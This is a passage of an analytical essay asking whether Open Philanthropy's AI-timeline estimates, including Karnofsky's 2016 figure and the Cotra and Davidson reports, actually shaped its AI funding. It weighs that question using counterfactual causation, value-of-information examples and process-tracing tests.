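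This seriously weakens the estimate as a forecast. It matters less for judging whether the estimate influenced the ranking, since people often act on beliefs they can't document. But without notes of the talks, outsiders can't tell how strongly the advisers argued for short timelines, or whether Karnofsky already leaned that way when he began asking.

Karnofsky called all three advisers "close friends I've met through GiveWell and effective altruism", described them as relatively junior, and accepted that they did not represent the field. At least two of them, Steinhardt and Amodei, had advised him for years, and had joined him in a 2013 meeting with MIRI about its strategy. But he said that they did excellent research, and that he had no access to equally detailed discussions among anyone else. Ideally he would have brought in leading scientists from many parts of AI, but he doubted that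 such busy people would give the time.

That explains why Karnofsky relied on his advisers, but it doesn't remove the risk of bias. He had worried that people who answer timeline surveys might be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the same worry applies to his advisers. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews, a former sceptic, recalls that Olah and others in this circle made a "really heavy personal bet" on AI being a huge deal. People who stake their careers on a technology probably expect it to matter soon. They may still be right, and Matthews now thinks this group was, but no one had that hindsight in 2016.

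Karnofsky's ties to this circle later became closer. Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic. 80,000 Hours notes that Karnofsky's wife is its president, and Wiblin says Karnofsky has since joined the company. These ties don't show what he thought in 2016, but they make it harder to treat his advisers as independent experts.

Karnofsky feared that he might be in an "echo chamber", with his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his views too much, although he didn't think this was fatal. To get outside it, he and his colleagues requested conversations with 35 AI researchers they did not already know well in the couple of months before the announcement, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. They held 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories.

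Staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected and became slightly more positive about the cause. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of the researchers had not spent much time on the risks of advanced AI, and the conversations were often short. A few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Staff also sought reactions to their views and plans, and a researcher could find a plan reasonable without having independent grounds for a 10% chance.

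The estimate may have justified a choice Karnofsky had already made. He had hoped to make AI a priority since June 2014, before his view of timelines changed, and the advisers did much of their work on core problems when the decision was near or already made. A probability of at least 10% is also easier to defend than a specific date. Karnofsky did not respond to this suspicion directly.

There are still good reasons to doubt this. His enthusiasm in 2014 was not enough to put AI at the top, since Open Philanthropy still ranked it below biosecurity in March 2015. He also volunteered that AI would probably have been a focus area without the estimate, which would be an odd admission from someone using the estimate to make his case look stronger. And he set out which findings would have changed his mind. This doesn't prove that the estimate changed the ranking, since his enthusiasm and the estimate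 may have strengthened each other, but on balance it supports his account.

People who knew the organisation argued about this again in December 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI opened an online thread titled *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed Open Philanthropy's funding had followed the view that AGI was probably 30 years away or more. The organisation had also conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, but he did not think that helped.

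One reply is evidently Karnofsky's, since its writer says he oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He wrote that a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He also spent considerable time in those years asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. A funder can therefore expect AGI to be decades away and still plan for it to arrive much sooner, which is how Karnofsky described his priorities in 2016.

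Another participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quoted the first of Karnofsky's two statements from 2016 as proof that short timelines had strongly affected the grantmaking strategy. Karnofsky claimed less than that, because he was writing about how high a priority to give the cause. The participants were also recalling events up to nine years old, in a dispute about whether Open Philanthropy had judged AI well. Their memories support what Karnofsky wrote at the time, but they can't show that the estimate decided any particular grant.

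## The case that the 2020–2021 reports were an input

Open Philanthropy had already made AI a priority when it began its long reports on AI timelines, but it had not decided how to spend most of its money. Karnofsky wanted the reports to help with that decision. Whether they were a real input depends partly on that intention and partly on whether the researchers could have reached a result that weakened the case for prioritizing AI.

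### What the research was for

In 2018 Open Philanthropy could either spend more on causes that produce results fairly soon, such as farm animal welfare, or save the money for work on the long-term future, including AI, where it had fewer good grants ready to make. Karnofsky wrote in his review of that year that Open Philanthropy had decided to save more for now because it wanted greater confidence in its choice of causes before raising budgets.

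He expected worldview investigations to supply much of this confidence, along with a new effort to measure what past grants had achieved. He planned little other research on choosing causes in 2019. So the timeline work could influence a real decision.

But Open Philanthropy kept making AI grants while it waited for the research. Karnofsky planned to continue funding the existing programmes, including AI, and he already tentatively expected to recommend large sums for long-term causes. The research could have changed the size of those sums, but Open Philanthropy was already leaning towards long-term causes when it began the work.

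A year later, Karnofsky was more specific in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. He distinguished "long-termist" giving, which aims directly at better long-term outcomes for civilisation, from "near-termist" giving. Open Philanthropy had to divide its money between the two and then choose causes within each. Karnofsky called worldview investigations "crucial" for dividing the money and for choosing among long-termist causes. They mattered less for choosing near-termist causes, which was the job of a separate team led by Berger. Karnofsky still thought it reasonably likely that long-termist work would get more than half of all available capital, so even a small change in the division would have moved a lot of money.

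By then Karnofsky had put the whole team on whether there was "a strong case for reasonable likelihood" of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. The researchers had started with several questions about AI risk, but he narrowed the work because it proved much harder than he had expected. Each question drew on several academic fields, and an analyst had to learn enough of each to make judgement calls without becoming an expert.

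Open Philanthropy gave up its other investigations for this one, which suggests that it thought the answer mattered. The wording is less reassuring, because researchers looking for a strong case for a reasonable likelihood can succeed with quite a wide range of probabilities, and Karnofsky did not say how low a likelihood could be and still count as reasonable.

Cotra also thought the answer could affect priorities. In February 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested to her that even moving people's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2032 might not change much, because they mostly choose their work for other reasons. Cotra replied in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that he might be right about many individuals' careers, but that such a change "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization".

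In another answer, Ajeya Cotra said she most wanted forecasting that would help decide how much to prioritise AI over other existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Asking this presupposes that AI is one of the risks worth prioritising. She was also trying to estimate how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. Open Philanthropy expected better grants to appear in later years, so it made sense to turn down a grant if the money would do more good later. A forecast of early transformative AI would weaken the argument for waiting.

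The blogger Scott Alexander, an outsider to Open Philanthropy, described why it commissioned Cotra's report in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in AI safety, so its decisions mattered a lot and it badly wanted to get them right. He thought the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding, but he named no grant that it had affected. He also seems to have the date wrong, since he wrote that Open Philanthropy asked for the report in 2020, while Cotra remembered starting work on it in mid-2019.

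All this is good evidence that Open Philanthropy meant to use the research, but weaker evidence that it did. In his review of 2020, Karnofsky wrote that a model two colleagues had built to work out how fast to spend near-termist money had "informed our decision" to give $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. He named no such decision for the timeline reports, describing them only as relevant to future funding priorities. The reports were still new, and Cotra's was a draft, so they may not have had time to affect a budget.

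### How Cotra reached her estimate

Cotra used facts about biology as "anchors" for the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model. Alexander explains her method step by step in a post on Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra started with Carlsmith's report on the brain, in which he estimated that matching what a human brain does would probably take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ basic arithmetic operations per second. A middle value of 10¹⁵ comes from multiplying the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ connections between cells by about one signal per second for each connection and perhaps one operation per signal. Cotra guessed that AI would be about ten times less efficient than the brain, so she raised the figure to 10¹⁶.

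That is the computation needed to run such a model, and training it takes far more. Cotra assumed the model would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 10¹¹. She then estimated the computation needed for training from the pattern of earlier machine-learning projects.

The answer depended heavily on the "horizon", which is roughly how long the model must act before it can learn whether it did well. A slot machine player finds out within a second, while someone founding a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know which horizon a transformative model would need, so she made separate estimates for minutes, hours and years.

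She also tried three quite different anchors. Two were the computation a human brain does while growing up and the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history. For the third, she treated the human genome as if it were a model's parameters. She then weighted each of the six estimates by how plausible she found it.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed for training | Cotra's weight |
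|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| A human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| The human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% outside the six. The largest estimate is 10¹⁷ times the smallest.

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra forecast when people could afford them. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the budget for the most expensive training project would be $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable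 when that budget covers the cost of the computation. According to Alexander, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

A rough calculation for 2036, when the 20 years of the 2016 estimate end, shows which of Cotra's choices matter most. On her assumptions, the biggest project could then spend about $45 billion. Computation would be about 84 times cheaper than in 2020, and better algorithms would reduce the amount needed by a factor of about 84. The project could therefore do the equivalent of about 3 × 10³¹ operations with 2020 methods. That is enough for the childhood estimate and the estimate with a horizon of minutes, but not for the other four. Her full model is more complicated because she spread each estimate over a wide range.

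Cotra's probability for 2036 therefore depends mostly on two estimates with a combined weight of 25%. She acknowledged that these two "drive short timelines in my model", and she saw separate reasons to be sceptical of each. If she had been a little more sceptical of both, her probability could have been below 10%.

The median date for transformative AI is less sensitive. When Alexander changed the weights, assumed that nobody would spend as large a share of national income on AI as Cotra expected, and used different rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, the median only moved from 2052 to about 2065. But Karnofsky had ranked AI highly because of the chance that transformative AI would come early, and that chance is much more sensitive to how Cotra weighted two of her six estimates.

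In early 2021, Cotra estimated a 12–15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 70–80% chance this century, with a median of 2055. She called the 2036 figure "kind of the original question", so she knew which belief she was testing. Her estimate for 2036 is slightly above Karnofsky's minimum of 10%.

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was worthless. In a December 2021 essay, which Alexander summarises, he pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Computers became as powerful as Moravec expected almost exactly on time, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected researchers to find entirely new methods, which Cotra's steady rate of algorithmic improvement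 would not capture.

Karnofsky's reply to him is evidence of how Open Philanthropy's leader used the report. He wrote that he was interested in it "as a tool for analysis", not as the way to get his own probabilities. So he did not simply adopt Cotra's numbers, though they may have been one influence on his judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concedes that her forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, but Open Philanthropy could still have relied on it in 2021, before anyone knew that.

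### How Davidson reached his

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works and how well it was doing. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person hears only how many researchers and how much computation the field has, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson then asks what chance this person should give to AGI by a certain year.

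A very simple answer uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After *N* failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*N* + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of a success by the end of 2036 was about 20%.

Davidson rejected this because the same rule gives researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is unreasonably high for such an ambitious project. So he replaced the 2 with a number *m*, which makes the chance of success 1/*m* in the first year and 1/(*N* + *m*) after *N* failures. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is then 16/(*m* + 79). It is 9% if *m* is 100, about 4% if *m* is 300, and 1.5% if *m* is 1,000.

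Nearly everything now depends on *m*, which represents how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other technologies, giving most weight to ambitious goals that a serious scientific field is trying to reach. Such fields have sometimes succeeded within decades. For instance, physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atom bomb by 1945. Davidson wanted to allow at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first 50 years of research, so *m* can't be much above 1,000.

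Other comparisons made him more cautious. If AGI would transform work and society, it belongs with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, the only two such transformations he counted in history. Even after allowing for today's faster technological progress, he concluded that *m* should be at least 100. He gave less weight to comparisons with other technologies that scientists are working towards and with famous mathematical conjectures. He chose roughly 300 as his single value and admitted that other people would have chosen differently.

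He then adjusted for how fast the field was growing. In a typical field, the number of researchers grows by about 4% a year, so he counted each 4% of growth as one trial. His preferred source suggested that the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, which meant nearly three trials a year instead of one. He treated computation similarly, counting each 20% increase as a trial.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
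|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in AI researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's combined chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For his central estimate, Davidson gave the three versions equal weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He set these weights by intuition. His combined estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

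Davidson's most useful result is probably about past failure. In his framework, 64 years of failure to build AGI are a good reason not to put the probability of AGI by 2036 much above 15%, but they can't justify going below 5%. Anyone who wants a lower figure has to believe that AGI looked extremely hard from the start, or use evidence that Davidson left out, such as how far current systems fall short. This removes a common objection to the 2016 estimate, that AGI must be far away because researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s.

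One objection to Davidson's model is that it treats AI research as a series of independent trials, when researchers build on earlier work. Davidson tested this objection with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the chance of success per trial was within a factor of two of his original model's, though he had tried only a few such models and did not consider the question settled.

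The growth reports by Roodman and Davidson address another part of the argument, which is whether growth could again speed up as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. If economic history had shown that it couldn't, the case for prioritising AI would have been weaker even if AGI were coming soon.

### Comparing the reports with the 2016 estimate

Davidson could have chosen any year for his main result, and he explained in a footnote that he used 2036 so that readers could easily compare his conclusions with Karnofsky's 2016 statement.

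Suppose Karnofsky had meant exactly 10% over 20 years, with the same chance each year. By the end of 2020, four of those years had passed without transformative AI. The chance for the remaining 16 would be 1 − 0.9^(16/20), or about 8.1%, close to Davidson's central estimate of 8%.

The striking match between Davidson's and Karnofsky's estimates proves very little. Davidson's 8% is for AGI, and the chance of transformative AI by 2036 should normally be higher, so in this respect his result supports Karnofsky's estimate more strongly than the match suggests.

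Davidson's method also leaves out the evidence that mattered most to Karnofsky, which was researchers' views of what AI could not yet do. Davidson warned that this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best AI systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. When he assumed that nobody would build AGI before the end of 2028, his estimate for 2036 fell by roughly half, which would leave about 4%, well below Karnofsky's figure.

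Most importantly, Karnofsky said at least 10%, so Davidson had no exact number to match. The constant yearly rate is also an assumption. If Karnofsky had expected nearly all of the probability to fall after 2020, almost the full 10% would have remained, and Davidson's central estimate would have been a little below it. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% is compatible both with Karnofsky being right and with his estimate being ten times too high.

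Cotra's 12–15% is a better check. She was forecasting transformative AI itself, for the same year, and she took account of how AI research was going. But she and Davidson did not work independently. Davidson used Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending in the version of his model based on computation, and he used her figures and Carlsmith's for his comparisons with biology. If Carlsmith had badly misjudged the brain's computing power, all three reports would have been affected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

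### Could the reports have overturned the commitment?

There are good signs that the researchers were running a real test. Davidson published a central estimate below 10% and a low one of 1%, which he is unlikely to have done if his job was to defend Karnofsky's number. He and Cotra both released tools that let readers enter their own assumptions. Cotra shared her draft in September 2020 in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), where she asked readers for feedback and warned that many of her numbers were still changing. She also wrote that her conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

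Outside academics also reviewed the work, and Davidson published their reviews with his replies. The people he thanked for reviewing the full report include the philosopher Alan Hájek and the economist Robin Hanson. Reviewers suggested comparing AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Most of those have never been achieved, so giving them much weight would have lowered his estimate. He listed the suggestions but kept his own comparisons.

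The two most detailed reviews of Cotra's report, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* and an external review by Jennifer Lin, appeared in the autumn of 2022, according to the links under *Draft report on AI timelines*. They could not have changed any decision Open Philanthropy made in the first two years after the draft. Roodman was also Cotra's colleague, and his own report was part of the same programme.

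Cotra says she became more sceptical of short timelines after she began studying the arguments closely in 2019. This is also some evidence that the reports were an input, because someone who was only collecting support for her employer's position would be less likely to say so.

But the same account shows that the research drew heavily on the estimate it was testing. Cotra first took seriously the possibility that transformative AI could come fairly soon when she read Karnofsky's 2016 post. Over the next few years she talked to him and to technical advisers, and learned that many of them believed a simple argument. If a model the size of a brain could be transformative, they could estimate the computation needed to train it, and somebody would be able to afford that much within a couple of decades. She found the comparison with biology appealing and based her report on it.

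Open Philanthropy had one of its own staff test an argument that its advisers had given her. Paul Christiano, then her fiancé, helped her, and Carlsmith had also consulted him about the brain. Davidson thanked Beckstead, who had been working on AI risk with Karnofsky since 2016, for prompting his report and guiding it throughout. Karnofsky also commented on Davidson's report. Both reports depend on weights that the researchers chose by judgement, and people who talk to each other every day are likely to find similar things plausible, though this doesn't mean that they reached the wrong answer.

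Open Philanthropy may also have looked harder for reasons to shorten its timelines than for reasons to lengthen them. In February 2021 Cotra mentioned internal projects that "could convince us of timelines significantly shorter" than hers, but none that might convince them of longer ones. She was replying to someone who expected AI much sooner than she did, so the omission may only reflect the question. Still, a funder that wanted to know whether it was giving too much to AI would have had at least as much reason to look for evidence of longer timelines.

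Around 2020, Open Philanthropy's general view seems to have been close to Cotra's result. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who said he had some inside knowledge, recalled a median of about 30 years until AGI. He said Open Philanthropy published the reports to improve public discussion, not to promote that view. Cotra's work may have led staff to the view, or they may have already held it. A comment in the same thread describes Open Philanthropy as confidential about its beliefs at the time, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which came first.

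The biggest weakness is that nobody said what a bad result would have changed. In 2016 Karnofsky had at least listed findings that would lower his estimate. In his reviews for 2018, 2019 and 2020, he gave no probability below which AI would lose its rank or its share of the money. He wrote that he would welcome a change of mind, but did not say what Open Philanthropy would then do differently.

Karnofsky said in 2016 that AI would have stayed a focus area even if transformative AI within 20 years had been very unlikely, so a low estimate would probably not have ended the programme, but it could have made AI a lower priority. If Cotra and Davidson had both arrived at 1% or 2%, Karnofsky could hardly have kept citing a substantial chance of transformative AI by 2036 as a reason to save billions for long-termist work. He would have had to rely on his other arguments, which included the size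 of the stakes and the benefit of building a research field early.

A smaller change might have made no difference. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubted that Open Philanthropy had many promising 30-year research programmes and many 5-year ones to choose between. He thought good projects of either kind were so scarce that a funder would pay for any it could find. If he was right, a timeline report could still affect how much money Open Philanthropy saved for AI, but it would have much less effect on which grants it made that year.

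## What would count as evidence of influence

Nobody can observe what Open Philanthropy would have done without its timeline research, or with different findings, so we have to infer any influence from records such as memos, plans and budgets. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what it means for one event to depend on another, and political scientists have methods for assessing this kind of evidence.

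### When a decision depends on research

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known definition of causal dependence in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). One event depends on a separate event if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second. Lewis later adapted this to events that involve chance, so that a grant depends on a report if the grant would have been much less likely without it. This version suits grantmaking better because few decisions are certain in advance.

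Open Philanthropy's interest in AI came before Cotra's report and led to both the report and the AI grants. To test whether the report influenced the grants, we should imagine that only the report was missing and that everything before it was the same, including Karnofsky's interest in AI. If we instead reasoned that without the report Open Philanthropy can't have cared much about AI, and so would have made fewer AI grants, we would be mistaking an effect of that interest for an effect of the report. Lewis called this kind of reasoning "backtracking" and excluded it. So the fact that a funder pays for research on a subject and also makes grants in it is no evidence that the research led to the grants.

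The definition gives odd results when a decision has several reasons and each would have been enough on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their usual example is a victim whom several assassins shoot at the same moment. No single shot made the difference, yet the shooting killed him. Similarly, a funder might support a research group both because the stakes are high and because transformative AI may come soon. If either reason would have been enough, the funder would still have made the grant without the other, so by this definition the grant depended on neither.

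Lewis thought people had no clear judgements about such cases. Karnofsky's remark that AI would probably have been a focus area without the 2016 estimate may describe one. The remark implies that his other reasons were sufficient, but the estimate could still have helped persuade him.

There are two practical ways around this. The first is to remove reasons in groups and ask whether the funder would still have made the grant without any of the reasons in a group. The second is to ask about the grant's size or date, because a funder that would have given anyway might have given less, or a year later.

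Sometimes a decision is made for one reason when another would have led to the same decision. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. Her shot kills the dictator, but the dictator would have died without it. Lewis still counted her shot as a cause by tracing the steps in between. Once her bullet is in the air, the second assassin has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, which in turn depends on her firing.

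For a funder, the steps between a reason and a decision might be a draft that someone reads, a note that person writes about it, and a budget that changes after the note. If there are records of steps like these for one reason but not for another, the first is much more likely to have influenced the decision.

Research that confirms a funder's plans can still matter, just as a safety inspection matters even when it finds no fault. But the researchers must have been able to reach a conclusion that counted against the plans, and someone must have been ready to act on it in time to withhold the money. Outsiders will have difficulty telling whether research that confirmed the plans met these conditions, because it looks the same either way.

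### What a report is worth: an illustrative example

Economists use "value of information" to measure how much research could improve a decision. It is the expected gain from choosing after seeing the result instead of before. The illustrative example below takes its three probabilities from Davidson's low, central and high estimates of AGI by 2036, and the other numbers are made up.

A funder can pay 5 for a programme that is worth 100 if transformative AI comes within 20 years and nothing otherwise. The programme is therefore worth funding if the chance of transformative AI in that time is above 5%. A report on that chance is due soon, and the funder will believe whatever figure it contains.

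| Figure in the report | Chance of this figure | Gain from funding | Expected gain if it funds regardless | Expected gain if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1 − 5 = −4 | −0.8 | 0 (it doesn't fund) |
| 8% | 60% | 8 − 5 = 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 18% | 20% | 18 − 5 = 13 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The report is worth 4.4 − 3.6 = 0.8. This value comes entirely from the one case in five where the funder learns that the programme isn't worth funding and avoids a loss of 4. If waiting for the report would lose the funder more than 0.8, for instance because the best people take other jobs, the funder should go ahead without it.

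Now suppose the programme costs only 1. Even if the report gives 1%, the programme breaks even, so no result would justify refusing it. The funder can expect 7.6 whether or not it waits for the report, so the report is worth nothing to this decision, however good the research is. If the programme instead costs 8.6, the funder is indifferent between funding and refusing before it sees the report, and the report is worth about 1.9.

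Research is therefore most valuable when the decision is close. Starting work on a neglected cause usually costs little compared with what it might achieve, so a timeline report is unlikely to change that decision. It could more easily change how much a funder spends, because a funder that keeps adding money eventually reaches grants that are barely worth making, and a modest change in the probability can decide whether it makes them. The amount Open Philanthropy spent on AI could therefore have depended on its research even if its decision to have an AI programme did not. This assumes that money, rather than a shortage of projects or staff, limited its grants.

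The example also shows how little an outsider can learn. At a cost of 5, a funder that uses the report makes the grant after a result of 8%, as it would have with no report. A funder that planned to ignore the report would also make the grant. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of funder equally likely should still think so after seeing the 8% and the grant.

### Three ways of using research

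Scholars of public policy usually distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of research, and often credit the distinction to Carol Weiss of Harvard University. Her own lists were longer, and one from a 1979 paper had seven meanings of research use, according to AcaWiki's summary, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*.

*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) briefly defines the three kinds of use. In instrumental use, a study leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, which is almost the same as counterfactual dependence. Open Philanthropy would have used Davidson's report this way if it had cut or raised its AI budget because of his 8% estimate.

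In conceptual use, a study gives people new ideas about an issue without changing what they decide. Cotra's report would qualify if it got staff into the habit of asking when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, although some of Open Philanthropy's advisers already thought in those terms.

In symbolic use, people cite a study to justify a view they already hold. An example would be quoting Cotra's 12–15% figure to defend a ranking that Karnofsky had announced in 2016.

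Conceptual use may have more effect on decisions than this definition allows. Weiss's 1987 address to evaluators, *Evaluation for Decisions*, reported that a single study rarely changes the programme it evaluates. But ideas from research spread among the people involved and gradually shape later policy, a process she and others called "enlightenment". If that happened at Open Philanthropy, the reports might have affected grants years later, when nobody remembered where the ideas had come from.

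Weiss also observed that many decisions have no clear date. People take small steps that close off some options, and no one sees until afterwards that they made a decision. Open Philanthropy came to prioritize AI partly in this way, since it made the first grant and hired Dewey before Karnofsky explained the new priority. Someone looking for a single meeting where the timeline estimate decided the outcome might find none, even if the estimate mattered a great deal.

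Studies of government suggest symbolic use is common. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes the political scientist William Gormley, who thought officials more often use science to reinforce an opinion than to form a new one. According to the National Academies' *Decision Making for the Environment* (2005), the kinds of information officials use most include information from their own agency and information that supports decisions they have made on other grounds. Open Philanthropy's reports came from its own staff and broadly supported the 2016 estimate, so a sceptic has some reason to suspect they served mainly as support.

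Weiss blamed many of the evaluators' disappointments on their habit of writing for a "benevolent despot" who would read the results and act on them, when many groups with conflicting interests shared control of government. But Open Philanthropy was much closer to what the evaluators had imagined, because a few people made the main decisions and one couple supplied most of the money.

In 1979, Weiss listed the conditions for commissioned research to settle a decision directly, including people with the authority to decide, a well-defined decision, and clear-cut findings that arrive in time. Open Philanthropy had people with that authority. It was much less clear what they would decide based on the reports, and a range of 1% to 18% is hardly clear-cut. Direct influence was therefore more likely there than in a typical government department, but still far from certain.

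### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Political scientists often explain single events through "process tracing", which means looking within the case for evidence that would distinguish between explanations. Stephen Van Evera described four tests for such evidence in 1997, and Andrew Bennett later built on them. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies the tests by whether an explanation has to pass and whether passing is enough to accept it.

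The table applies them to the claim that one of the 2020–2021 reports changed how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI. The examples show what evidence would pass, whether or not such evidence exists.

| Test | Must the claim pass? | Is passing enough? | What would pass here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | A plan, written before the reports, to use them in choosing causes |
| Hoop | Yes | No | An email showing that the people who set the budget knew the results beforehand |
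| Smoking gun | No | Yes | A grant memo, written before approval, that raises the amount because of a report's number |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A budget rule tied to a probability, fixed before the research, and a budget that then follows it |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence, which only slightly favours a claim, is easy to find. One example is Karnofsky's description of worldview investigations as a key input. Collier notes that several such pieces together can amount to important evidence. They need to come from different sources, though, so three annual reviews by Karnofsky are weaker evidence than the matching recollections of three people.

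Hoop tests are better at ruling claims out. Collier illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", where one suspect in a killing had carried a possible weapon, which kept him under suspicion but didn't prove him guilty. The claim that the 2020 reports led to the 2016 priority fails its hoop test because nobody had started writing them in 2016. The claim that Davidson's report influenced decisions made after its publication in March 2021 passes, since Karnofsky had commented on the report, but this shows only that he could have used it.

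Whether a memo is a smoking gun depends largely on its wording. A memo that mentions Cotra's 12–15% in a paragraph of background is only a straw in the wind, because its author may simply have wanted a respectable citation. A memo would be much stronger evidence if its first draft recommended $2 million and its second, written after the author had read Cotra's report, recommended $4 million and gave her number as the reason. Collier makes the same point about an odd knife in the Holmes story, which is damning or mildly suspicious depending on what the detective already knows.

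A missing smoking gun is harder to interpret. Collier says that failing this test does not reject a claim, but according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, it does weaken the claim. How much depends on whether the investigator would have seen the evidence if it existed. Outsiders rarely see a private funder's memos, so they can conclude very little from not finding a smoking gun. Someone who had read all the internal files and found nothing could conclude a lot more.

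A budget rule would be the best evidence. Suppose Open Philanthropy had written in 2019 that AI would get 30% of its long-termist money if the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2036 was above 10%, and 15% if it was below 5%. If the budget then followed the rule, it would be hard to argue that the reports were only for show. Ignoring the rule would seriously weaken the claim of influence. A credible rule would help even if the estimate never fell below 5%, because it would record what Open Philanthropy had intended to do in that case. Karnofsky's annual reviews set no such threshold.

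Collier says that single tests this strong are rare in social science, so researchers usually combine weaker ones until only one explanation is left. Holmes can do this because he has a short list of suspects and is looking for one killer. This method works less well for Open Philanthropy's funding, because high stakes and short timelines may both have persuaded the same people, and evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

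Investigators can also look for side effects, an approach Collier takes from the political scientist James Mahoney. If the reports had convinced staff that transformative AI was likely to come sooner, they should have changed more than the AI budget. One might expect more grants that pay off within five years, fewer that take decades, and less money saved for later. Side effects are usually only weak evidence ("straws in the wind"), but they are useful because a funder that merely wanted to justify its AI budget would have had no reason to produce them.

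### Ranking the evidence

Internal records from before a decision are the best evidence of influence. They are the most likely to contain direct proof, and staff wrote them for colleagues whose agreement they needed. But staff write memos partly to get grants approved, so they may include whatever arguments they expect to work. Even complete files would miss many of the conversations that persuaded Karnofsky.

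Public statements made before or at the time of a decision come next, because the speaker doesn't yet know how things will turn out and has less reason to adjust the account. Karnofsky's 2016 remarks about what he would have done without his estimate are an example. A public promise to use research is much weaker evidence than a record of someone using it.

Changes in spending rank third as evidence. They are easy to verify, but the reasons for them are often unclear. An AI budget may grow because of new research, but also because of new staff, better applicants, richer donors or news about AI. A flat budget doesn't prove that research had no effect, since the budget might have fallen without it. The most informative change is a departure from a plan the funder wrote shortly before the research came out, because the plan gives some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

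Statements made after a decision are usually the weakest of the four, though people rely on them heavily. *Looking both ways* (Newson, King and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 144 studies of how research affects health policy and found that most had gathered their evidence retrospectively. Studies that began with a piece of research and looked for its effects usually did so 2 to 20 years after the findings were available, and they tended to ask researchers about the impact of their own work.

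Newson and colleagues warn that starting from the research can exaggerate its influence, because the investigator looks less closely at other factors that shaped the decision. Working backwards from the decision corrects for this, but may miss a particular study's role. They suggest combining the two approaches. For Open Philanthropy, that means tracing whether and how each report was used, and identifying the reasons for each grant.

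Both funders and authors have motives to overstate the influence of research. Weiss pointed out that citing studies makes officials look like good decision makers, who are supposed to study the facts. A funder that has paid for years of research doesn't want to have wasted the money, and an author hopes the work mattered. But if a forecast later looks bad, the people who used it may prefer to say they never took it very seriously.

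Honest people can get this wrong too. The National Research Council doubts that people who use research can draw sharp distinctions when explaining how they use it. Someone who has read three reports and talked for two years to the researchers who wrote them probably can't say which belief came from which conversation. Those researchers may know even less, unless they were present when the budget was set.

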